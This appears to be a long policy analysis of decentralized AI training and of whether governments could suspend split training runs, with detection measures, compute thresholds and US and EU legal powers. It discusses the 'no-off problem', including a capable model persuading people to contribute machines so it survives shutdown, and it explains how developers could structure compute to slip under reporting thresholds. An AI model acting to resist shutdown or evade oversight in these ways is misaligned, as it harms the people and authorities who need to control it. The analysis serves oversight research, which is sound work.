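With nine participants in three groups, each round leaves about 26 percent of the disagreement that remained before it, so five rounds leave roughly 0.1 percent of the original. Even when participants are paired at random, each round cuts the disagreement by at least half, however many participants there are.

The experiments with Moshpit SGD used small models, each with fewer than 30 million weights. Moshpit SGD trained an image model 1.3 times as fast as competing decentralized methods, and a language model 1.5 times as fast on cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time. The design still needs people to write the software, choose the model and text, and tell newcomers the address of at least one participant.

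Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, lists five properties that large-scale decentralized training would need:

- It works over ordinary internet connections.
- It can train models too large for any one participant.
- Participants can join and leave freely.
- It can use machines of very different speeds.
- It withstands participants who deliberately send bad updates, which in Long's view rules out a master machine.

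In late 2024, Long found that no system had all five. Runs since then have combined several. Covenant-72B resisted bad updates over the open internet, but it used a central validator, and every participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis-8B divided the model's layers among consumer machines.

No published run of Covenant-72B's size has worked without a coordinator. The volunteer run of 2021 trained a model with only 72.5 million weights, a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B. Long notes that even then the organizers admitted machines from an approved list. Central components are simpler to build and help keep out attackers, so developers have good reasons to keep them even when they would like to remove them.

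### The no-off problem

Long asks what would happen if developers did remove them. A few people can cut the power to a data center, but in a fully decentralized network the model survives as long as the remaining machines can hold it. Stopping it requires getting nearly all the participants to leave within a short time. Long calls this the no-off problem and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the approach.

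Payment makes the problem worse because, if the model earns money, existing participants lose income by leaving and newcomers have a reason to replace them. Long adds that a sufficiently capable model might persuade people to contribute more machines, whether or not it had anything like intentions of its own. Part of this concerns finished models in use, but a training run that pays its participants has the same problem.

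How many machines a government must remove to stop the system depends on how the model is spread across them. Suppose a network divides a model into seven groups of layers, with ten machines holding each group, and nobody keeps a checkpoint elsewhere. If a government removes half the machines at random, the chance that at least one copy of every group survives is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁷, or about 99 percent. If it removes 90 percent, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If each of the 70 machines instead held the whole model, removing 90 percent would leave seven complete copies. The no-off problem is therefore hardest when participants hold complete copies of the model.

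Long suggests one emergency measure, the model derailment attack, in which outsiders join the run and repeatedly send bad updates. This could work if the network keeps participants honest by requiring deposits, recalculating a few of their updates, and taking the deposits of those who cheated. A government could accept losing its deposits in order to ruin the run.

Better checking would prevent this. In 2024 Long knew of no effective way to prove that someone had calculated a large model's gradients correctly, partly because different machines round numbers differently. INTELLECT-2 later used a method that tolerates such differences, but only to check generated attempts. Covenant-72B's validator limited the size of updates and tested whether they helped, so a few hostile participants would have had little influence. The checks in both runs depended on trusted central machines, which an order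 could also target.

If derailment failed, the only remaining option might be to disrupt communications physically. That would also cut off other users of the same networks.

### Could decentralization still reduce risk?

Despite the no-off problem, Long argues that decentralized training would make AI safer on balance. He is the founder of Pluralis, which develops this kind of training, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He gives four main reasons:

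- Companies would have less reason to race one another if the largest models required them to pool their machines.
- Smaller countries could own part of a leading model and influence its design instead of depending on a few foreign suppliers.
- The training methods and data would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden or dangerous behavior.
- Nobody could take the complete weights out of the network, so no one could secretly retrain the model for harmful purposes.

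The third reason has the most support from actual runs. Prime Intellect published the data and code for its models, and Covenant AI described its data and methods in detail. These disclosures help people examine a model but not stop its training.

The fourth applies only to a design that none of these runs used. Pluralis' *A Third Path* says the company wants to split the model among devices partly to protect the weights. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI released the full weights of their models, so anyone can now copy and retrain them. Keeping the weights inside the network could also make a model easier to destroy, because it would be lost once too few machines remained.

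The argument about racing depends on decentralized networks being able to gather far more computing power than any company. As evidence, Long compares Bitcoin mining, which used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, with the 350,000 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024, which would use roughly 0.24 gigawatts. That comparison is out of date, because the largest AI data center alone now draws about five times Meta's figure. Most Bitcoin machines also contain chips that can only mine. Companies that already have more computing power than any open network have little reason to give up control in exchange for a share of such a network.

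## Could a developer move the halted work elsewhere, and would anyone notice?

The 40-day delay in the four-provider example applies only if the developer finds no machines to replace provider A's. With replacements, the delay could shrink to about a week. New machines can join a run within hours, so the slowest part would probably be finding unused chips that have electricity. Outsiders might not notice the move, because each provider sees only its own customers' usage and nobody routinely adds the figures together.

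### What the developer needs

To restart A's share elsewhere, the developer needs a checkpoint that A does not control. In a DiLoCo run, a new site can copy the weights from B, C or D. If the only complete checkpoint were in A's storage, the developer would need A's help to retrieve it, and an order could forbid A from helping.

Copying a checkpoint over a fast link takes little time. Blagoev and colleagues' figure for checkpoint size works out to about 10 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint of a model with 400 billion weights is about 4 terabytes. A link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in just under an hour.

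The developer also needs a provider with free chips that will take the job. Some companies would turn away a customer whose run a government had just suspended, and others might not know about the order. (Whether the move breaches the order depends on how the government worded it.)

The training software has to work on the new chips, which is easiest if they are the same model as A's. Decoupled DiLoCo handles one common difficulty, chips that run at different speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a test on two generations of Google's chips in which the slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18 percent, and adding another 10 percent of artificial variation did not harm the model.

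But Google designs both generations and writes the software for them. A developer moving from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's would first have to adapt and test its code, unless it already trained on both.

### How quickly new machines can join

New machines joining INTELLECT-1 needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy the model. This delayed the run little, because Jaghouar and colleagues added machines only every few days. A one-hour pause every three days takes up 1.4 percent of the time. Connections between the machines carried 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, less than a large provider could offer.

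The Decoupled DiLoCo experiment with temporary learners, which were available for half of the computation, is a better guide to the effect of adding many machines. The table shows each run's duration as a percentage of the time taken without extra machines.

| Extra machines | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 25% more | 90% | 107% |
| 50% more | 83% | 109% |
| 100% more | 75% | 102% |
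| 300% more | 62% | 80% |

Doubling the number of machines cut training time by a quarter with Decoupled DiLoCo, but slightly lengthened the run with data parallelism. Under data parallelism, the added machines first had to receive the current state of the model, and each step then took longer because the replicas had to average their gradients across distant sites. A developer who uses data parallelism would therefore want replacement machines close to the remaining ones, which narrows the choice of provider.

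The model in this experiment was small, and Google already owned the extra machines. The developer in the example would first have to find a seller.

### Finding the machines

Computing power was scarce in late 2026. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes bitter rivals, including the companies of Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, forming alliances to get it. Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, but later cut the computing power of one of his teams in favor of another project. He soon left for OpenAI. The chief technology officer of San Francisco Compute, which rents out data-center capacity, travels the world looking for machines in places others have overlooked.

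Chips are also useless without electricity. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon was allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month, although some of its sites had no power for it.

If the run uses 100,000 chips, the developer has to replace 40,000, only about a quarter of 1 percent of the 15.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025. But the developer needs them in large groups with power and fast connections, and the market is so tight that most chips already have a user.

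A developer could probably move the halted work most quickly to computing capacity it already has elsewhere. A company with contracts at several cloud providers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, could reassign chips from smaller experiments or from serving customers. It would lose revenue and slow its other projects but would not need a new contract.

The order might also free up machines indirectly. If it only forbids A from working on this run, A can rent the 40,000 idle chips to another company. That company may then give up capacity elsewhere, and the developer can take that capacity.

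### The delay with replacement machines

Suppose the developer replaces A's whole share on day 60, 20 days after the order. In those 20 days, B, C and D have done 20 × 0.6 = 12 days' worth of work, which brings the total to 52. The remaining 48 days' worth now goes at full speed, and the run ends on day 108. The delay is 8 days instead of 40. In general, if a provider with a share s stops and the developer replaces all of it after r days:

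delay = r × s

In the formula, the delay does not depend on the date of the order, as long as the new machines arrive before the others finish the run. The next table gives the delay in days for an order to A on day 40, including the case where the developer can replace only half of what A supplied.

| Replacement found | After 1 day | After 5 days | After 20 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
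| All of A's share | 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| Half of A's share | 15 | 16 | 20 | 30 |

A developer that replaces only half of A's share loses at least 15 days, however fast it acts, so the amount of spare capacity matters more than the speed of the search. The developer could also make up lost time with extra machines: if it found one and a half times A's share after 20 days, the run would finish on day 100, as planned.

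These figures exclude the time needed to copy the checkpoint and adapt the software. That might take a day with the same chips and a good link, but it could take weeks with a different company's chips.

### Compute structuring

Whether an authority would notice the move depends partly on what the law requires companies to report. Some of the existing and proposed rules that Rahman (2026) reviews in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* set thresholds for the total computation that goes into a model. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 regulates developers who train models above 10²⁶. Splitting a run does not change this total, so the developer still has to comply. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported figures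 and have no independent technical way to check them.

Other rules count the machines in one cluster or one customer's usage at one company. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A developer can stay below such a threshold at every site and still exceed it many times over in total, which makes compute structuring possible.

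Suppose the run in the example needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a law requires each cloud company to report any customer who uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP for training. A's planned share is 8 × 10²⁵, B's is 6 × 10²⁵, C's is 4 × 10²⁵ and D's is 2 × 10²⁵. None of them has to report the customer, although the run is twice the limit.

Moving A's work splits the largest share of the training between two providers. By day 40, A has done 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a fifth company, E, takes over on day 60, it does 3.8 × 10²⁵ by the end. B, C and D each do slightly more than planned because the run lasts eight days longer, but even B reaches only about 6.5 × 10²⁵. The suspension therefore leaves A and E each with less than half of the reportable amount, even if the developer did not mean to hide anything.

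One remedy, proposed by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, is for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. With a warning at half the threshold, A and B would both have noticed the original run before it ended, but only B would notice it after the move.

### How large a hidden run could be

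Rahman's simulations suggest that a developer could exceed existing legal limits on training computation by combining sites that each fall below every proposed reporting threshold. In the simulations, the hardware costs millions of dollars for the lowest limit and billions for the highest.

The estimate goes well beyond what anyone has done. Rahman based the main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. Covenant-72B, the largest published run using methods of this kind, used about a hundredth of the computation that Rahman expects to be feasible. The simulations also assume that the developer has enough fresh training text and can go undiscovered for up to two years, though Rahman finds that six months would be enough to exceed the legal limits.

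Such a run would also be wasteful. At the largest scales, an ordinary data center could train a model at least as good with a fraction of the computation. Rahman considers the extra computation unattractive today, but thinks developers might accept it if regulation left them no easier route.

Rahman's imagined developer also starts with an advantage over the one in the example, because no authority knows about its project. Once a government has suspended a run, it knows who the developer is and can question its staff, suppliers and banks. A would also have records of the run, possibly including the internet addresses with which its machines exchanged updates, and those addresses could lead investigators to B, C and D.

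### What providers can already see

To bill customers and prevent fraud, cloud companies already record which chips their large customers use, for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they take. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as a monitoring tool that authorities could use now. Their main weakness is that each company has records only of activity on its own hardware, and a developer that trains on its own hardware does not appear in any other company's records.

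Software can also recognize training from such measurements. Classifiers trained on data from a supercomputing center at MIT identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But the customers in that data were not trying to hide anything, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers on customers who are. Accuracy also falls when a developer divides training among providers.

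*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) discusses why an attempt to disguise training might fail. When a model trains, it makes a prediction and then works backwards to calculate the gradient. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, so it uses more energy. A customer who rents machines controls only its own programs, while the provider can measure the hardware.

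Electricity use is easy to meter, but it is hard to tell from the readings whether a site is training AI. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Climate models and other scientific programs also draw steady power for weeks, and no published study shows how often a power-based detector would misclassify them as AI training.

Meters inside the chips would be more reliable. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but they were built for finding software faults, and someone with access to the chip's basic software could probably tamper with them. Secure versions would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough, so they would not be ready for a government that issued a suspension order in 2026.

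### Measures that need new rules

Rahman also rates six ways to find hidden distributed training. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. The last column of the table describes the situation in late 2026.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Voluntary tools; a US bill for exported chips |
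| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low | A US bill on chip smuggling |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Proposal |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Proposal |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | Rahman advises against it |
| Limits on connection speed | High | Low | Extreme | Rahman advises against it |

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and when it changes hands. It is well suited to detecting distributed training, because a divided run is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, which are harder to hide from the registry.

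Location checks would let the authorities test the registry's entries. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a signature that only that chip can produce. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server.

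*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that such checks are affordable, though not cheap, and recommends combining them with physical inspections. It also warns that the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It predicts that they will mainly produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs.

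Rahman points out that current chips lack built-in location checks, and that many could not gain them through an update. Nvidia may have less difficulty than this implies. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, that they could meet the anti-smuggling bill's demands. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and its industry association has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia already offers a voluntary tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

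The Chip Security Act would help only partly with a suspension order. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, lists it among three chip bills that senators planned to add to the annual defense bill, and Congress was still negotiating in mid-November. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which covers chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. If the developer in the example is American, the act could apply to D's chips but not to those of A, B and C. The government would have up to a year to bring in the requirement, and could choose periodic audits instead of electronic checks. Rehman objects that a site can prepare for a scheduled audit.

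A registry would also be incomplete from the start. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is more than ten times the number A supplies in the 100,000-chip example.

Rewarding whistleblowers requires no new hardware. Every extra site needs people to install and maintain the machines, any of whom could report the operation. Rahman models the rewards on the US program for securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. The Senate passed it in May 2026 (Senator Warner's office, 2026), but the House still had to approve it. The act would not cover an employee who reported that a suspended run had restarted at another company in the same country, so Rahman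 suggests a parallel program for unauthorized training.

Existing and proposed rules measure a cluster by its speed, but its memory determines how large a model it can hold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) would also require developers to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, as much as 16 H100s have. This threshold is part of a treaty proposed by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which employs Rahman and campaigns for an international halt to risky AI development. MIRI estimates that under the threshold a hidden developer would need five times as many sites and nearly twice as much money. Rahman's paper puts the extra cost lower, at about 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. By either estimate, a hidden run would still be possible, but it would be larger and easier to find.

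Inspectors who arrive at short notice could find evidence at one site that exposes the others. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities. With methods like Decoupled DiLoCo, training continues when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

Financial records may be the most useful evidence available today. Chips, buildings and staff for a large run cost so much that a private company would struggle to hide the payments, and investigators already know how to find people who split bank deposits to avoid triggering reports. In the example, a payment to E large enough to rent 40,000 chips would stand out in the developer's accounts. An authority would still need legal power to see the accounts and a reason to check them.

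Monitoring internet traffic is much less promising. Training data and updates are usually encrypted, and their volume can be small enough to resemble ordinary use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists help from internet companies as a possible response to distributed training, but likewise expects that a skilled opponent could get around it. Barnett also suggests a memory limit, a lower size limit for unmonitored clusters, and using intelligence agencies.

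### Sharing information between cloud companies

Most of these measures are designed to find hidden hardware. In the four-provider example, the hardware is in plain view at well-known companies that know who their customer is, but none of them has the others' records.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that a government program for sharing information between cloud companies could keep a developer from splitting a run to avoid detection. Kryś and colleagues think detection would be difficult without such sharing, and wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was not moving fast enough.

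Each company could report its largest customers and their chip-hours to one office every week. Before the order, the office would see the developer using 40,000 chips at A, 30,000 at B and 20,000 at C. After day 40 the entry for A would fall to zero, and after day 60 a new entry for 40,000 chips would appear at E. An official could then ask the developer what it was using those chips for.

This would work only if the companies knew who was behind each account. A developer might rent through a subsidiary or a partner, so the companies would have to check who ultimately owns and controls their customers, as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these checks as straightforward for a single company and coordination between companies as the hard part.

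The companies would also have to recognize training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* notes that Seferis and Fist's earlier argument that compute structuring is detectable depends on each cloud company correctly classifying the work on its own machines. Even a perfect system could miss training at D, which is abroad and might not take part.

The office would also have only 48 days to notice the move and act, because E's machines join on day 60 and the run ends on day 108. After that the model would be finished, and Barnett argues that it could be infeasible to prove that a developer had deleted every copy. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte.

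### Do compute thresholds still work?

Some critics think distributed training makes compute thresholds a poor basis for regulation altogether. The policy writer Dean Ball argued this in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He already had two other objections to thresholds. The first was that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers small companies, while a raised one would miss small models that have become as capable as earlier large ones. The second was that models that improve by reasoning for longer before they answer can be powerful without much training computation.

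If data centers have to verify only customers who use enough computing power to train a large model, a developer would know how small to make each part of a split run to avoid the check. Ball was less worried about OpenAI and its peers than about some less visible developer, and expected distributed training to improve rapidly because almost everyone would benefit. Large companies need power from several regions, universities and startups want to pool their chips, and Chinese developers want to get more out of the chips that export controls leave them.

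Ball also listed reasons for doubt. In 2024 it was unclear whether a run could span data centers with different owners or mix different kinds of hardware. Experiments have since done both, though in runs far smaller than a frontier run. INTELLECT-1 used machines from 30 independent contributors, and Decoupled DiLoCo ran on two generations of chips.

Heim and Pilz think the worry is overstated. They argue that because only about a dozen companies own enough hardware for a frontier run, however the developer arranges it, a government can track those companies' chip purchases. They also think even the separate sites would be too big to keep secret. Kryś and colleagues agree that the new methods change how developers can use computing power but do not reduce the amount they need, and expect chip export controls to remain useful.

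Part of this reply has weakened since 2025. Heim and Pilz also expected separate sites to need huge amounts of new fiber, which would involve visible construction. But simulations by Charles and colleagues suggest that DiLoCo could train a model the size of the largest Llama 3 over links of 13 gigabits per second, which existing data-center connections may be able to carry. Transformer's article adds that reinforcement learning could spread to smaller sites, though Ege Erdil cautioned that researchers did not yet understand this kind of training well.

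Ball's criticism is strongest against rules that apply to each building or provider separately, because a frontier developer could comply with them without hiding any chips. It does not show that a government would fail to find the chips if it looked across companies. For the largest runs, Heim and Pilz still seem right to reply that a developer would need 40,000 replacement chips, and that the few companies that could supply them are easy to identify.

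How long that remains true depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, which is still a large and expensive cluster. At the faster rate, it would take fewer than 30.

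## Whom must an order bind when the machines belong to several companies?

An authority that knows which companies supply the machines for a run still has to choose whom to command. The developer is usually the best choice, because it controls every site and knows its own providers. But a developer might refuse, and an open run might have no developer to name. In either case, the authority needs an order that binds the companies supplying the machines.

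### Developer, provider or coordinator

| Addressee | What it can stop | What the authority must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The job at every site | Who the developer is | It may refuse |
| One provider | Its own share | That it hosts part of the run | The other sites continue |
| Every provider | The whole run | The full list of providers | The list may be incomplete |
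| Host of the coordinating service | The merging of the sites' work | Where the service runs | The developer can usually replace it within days |

Splitting a run among providers raises the number of companies that an authority must find and command, but orders to providers can still work. In the four-provider example, an order to A alone only delays the run, but orders to all four would stop it. Splitting also does not defeat an order to the developer, provided the developer is identifiable and obeys.

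If the developer is obedient, an order to stop the training run is enough. The developer started the jobs at all four providers and can end them, even if the government doesn't know that provider C is involved. But if the order only requires the developer to stop training at provider A, the developer can comply fully and move the work to a fifth company.

Orders to a coordinating service are hard to write because a run may depend on more than one such service. Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralization, in which one server merges the model, from operational centralization, in which an organization tells each machine what to do and monitors it. Decoupled DiLoCo's syncer is an example of the first, and INTELLECT-2's orchestrator is an example of the second. If an order removed only the merging server, whoever managed the machines could direct them to a new one. Such an order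 is most useful alongside the others.

### Rules about facilities and rules about models

An order must also specify what has to stop. This can be a facility, a model, or a developer's work on a model.

Rules about facilities work poorly for training runs split across data centers. Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article published by the law firm Fenwick, that a split run could have escaped even one of the model thresholds in the 2023 US executive order. In Harned's reading, the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP applied only if the training took place in a single data center capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

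California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, combined both kinds of rule. It would have required developers, before they began training a very large model, to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model itself, and any derivatives under their control. Whether a modified model counted as a derivative or a new model depended on how much computation went into the modification. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the dividing line for fine-tuning was 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

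SB 1047 would also have required companies that operate computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models. That shutdown capability was most of what a provider would have needed to carry out a suspension order. The bill did not itself order anyone to stop a run, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a company that broke its rules.

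Under SB 1047, a cluster could span several data centers, as Harned notes, but its machines had to share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and together reach 10²⁰ operations per second. If four sites were joined by links of 13 gigabits per second, which may be enough for DiLoCo, each site would have had to reach that threshold on its own. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 100,000 of them. Provider A's 40,000 in the example would have fallen short, unless regulators counted the chip's faster, less precise arithmetic.

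A's share of the run is also below the 10²⁶ FLOP that defined a covered model, so none of the four providers would clearly have had to prepare a shutdown. The developer would have had to, because the whole run exceeds that figure.

### The EU's powers over models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a model's provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider is the organization that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. Renting out machines does not make a cloud company a provider under this definition.

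A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, counts toward the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Practice attempts that the model generates on a second cloud company's machines would probably count too.

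These powers concern a model's place on the European market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so the Commission has no clear power to halt a run on day 40. It could warn that it would keep the finished model out of Europe, which might be enough to make a commercial developer stop.

A developer with no plans to sell the model in Europe would have less to lose. Harned describes how a company could still use a large "teacher" model that it never offers in the EU to train a smaller "student" model below the threshold, then sell the student there. Harned doubts this would work, because the Commission can also classify models by their abilities.

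### The US proposals of 2026

Several bills in Congress would give the federal government more direct powers. In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu proposed that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The three most developed proposals instead give the main role to the Department of Commerce. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

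- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Schiff announced it on December 3, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model's release.

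All three would let the government block dangerous models. A license for releases affects training only indirectly, because a developer could finish a run and then fail to get approval. Under the SAFE draft, the government could also set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is such an input, so a limit on the total a developer uses could cover a run split across any number of sites.

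The SAFE draft's sponsors also want "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", in Representative Sara Jacobs' words, with civil penalties for violations, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. The power to halt would therefore exist well before the evaluators who could help check that a company had obeyed.

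The table compares these proposals with the two earlier laws. Only the AI Act is in force.

| Law or bill | Who receives the command | Object | Could it stop a run in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company that puts the model on the market | A model | Only through pressure |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, and operators of large clusters | A model and its training; a customer's machines | Yes, through a court |
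| Lieu's bill | An AI company | A model | Possibly |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, its affiliates and knowing helpers | The developer's work on a model | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | The developer | A model's release | Only indirectly |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer | A model, and the inputs to its development | Probably, by emergency order |

### The FRONTIER Act in detail

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, which dropped the original's limits on state laws, and other details may have changed too. But the July text shows how a legislature might write a suspension order that works when several companies own the machines.

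The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

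The order binds four groups:

- the developer named in it;
- the developer's affiliates, meaning companies in the same corporate group;
- successors and assigns, meaning those who take over the business or its rights;
- anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with any of these in the suspended work.

If Google were the developer, the order would automatically cover the parts of its corporate group that own the data centers. The developer in the example rents from unrelated companies, so the order would cover A, B, C and D only as members of the last group, and only once they knew about the order. The order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer. The Secretary must also send a copy to Congress within three days and publish final orders, but the rules on service and publication do not require anyone to tell the providers.

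By default, an order also covers models made by modifying the suspended model's weights and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. If a developer copied the day-40 checkpoint to a fifth company and resumed training there, the order would still apply, because the training would modify those weights. Using the teacher-and-student method would not avoid the order either.

The definitions do not make clear whether the bill covers unfinished runs. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the run in the example does not pass that figure until day 50. On day 40, the developer's lawyers could argue that no frontier model exists yet. The government could reply that the bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one, which would make little sense if the law applied only to finished models. The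 broader category of foundation model also requires that somebody has made the model available or used it in commerce. Adding a sentence that covers models in training would settle both points.

### How long a FRONTIER Act order could last

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent. After the order is issued, the developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and it ends seven days after the decision unless the Secretary issues a final order. If the developer asks for a hearing on the first day, the provisional order could therefore lapse after about 37 days.

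A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

Suppose a provisional order binds all four providers on day 40, a final order replaces it on day 85, and the Secretary does not renew the final order. The providers stay idle until day 175, then finish the remaining 60 days of training on day 235. If a permanent order instead bound only A and B, C and D would finish the run on day 240. A temporary order that reaches every provider can therefore delay a run about as long as a permanent one that misses 30 percent of the machines.

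Each violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million per day, and willful violations would be crimes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the developer in the example ignored the order for the remaining 60 days and the government counted one violation a day, the fines could reach $600 million. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $70 million to $100 million. At that rate, the fines would be three to four times the price of the run. A company that expected billions in revenue from the model might still pay the fines, so the threat of prosecution probably matters more.

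The summary also describes these orders as the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer refused to comply, an official who wanted the providers to cut it off on those grounds would have to rely on the clause about knowing helpers.

### Whom a court's injunction reaches

An authority may also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. In US federal courts, Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what an injunction must contain and whom it binds. The FRONTIER Act's clause on knowing helpers closely follows the rule's wording.

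The court must give its reasons, state the order's terms specifically, and describe in reasonable detail what the order forbids or requires. It cannot just refer to the complaint or another document. An order to "stop dangerous AI training" would be too vague. "Stop training the model that the developer began training on March 1 under these account numbers, at any location" would come much closer to being specific enough.

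The injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. Each must have actual notice. Formal delivery gives notice, but an email may be enough if the recipient plainly read it. The Supreme Court explained in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945) that binding nonparties is meant to keep a party from doing through helpers what the court has told it not to do.

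In the original example, the order told only A to stop supplying computing power. Sending a copy to B, C and D would not bind them, because they do not work for A and do not help A break the order by continuing to supply their own machines. The developer could also shift work to them without violating the order, because it did not forbid the training run.

If a court instead orders the developer to stop the run everywhere, the providers' positions differ:

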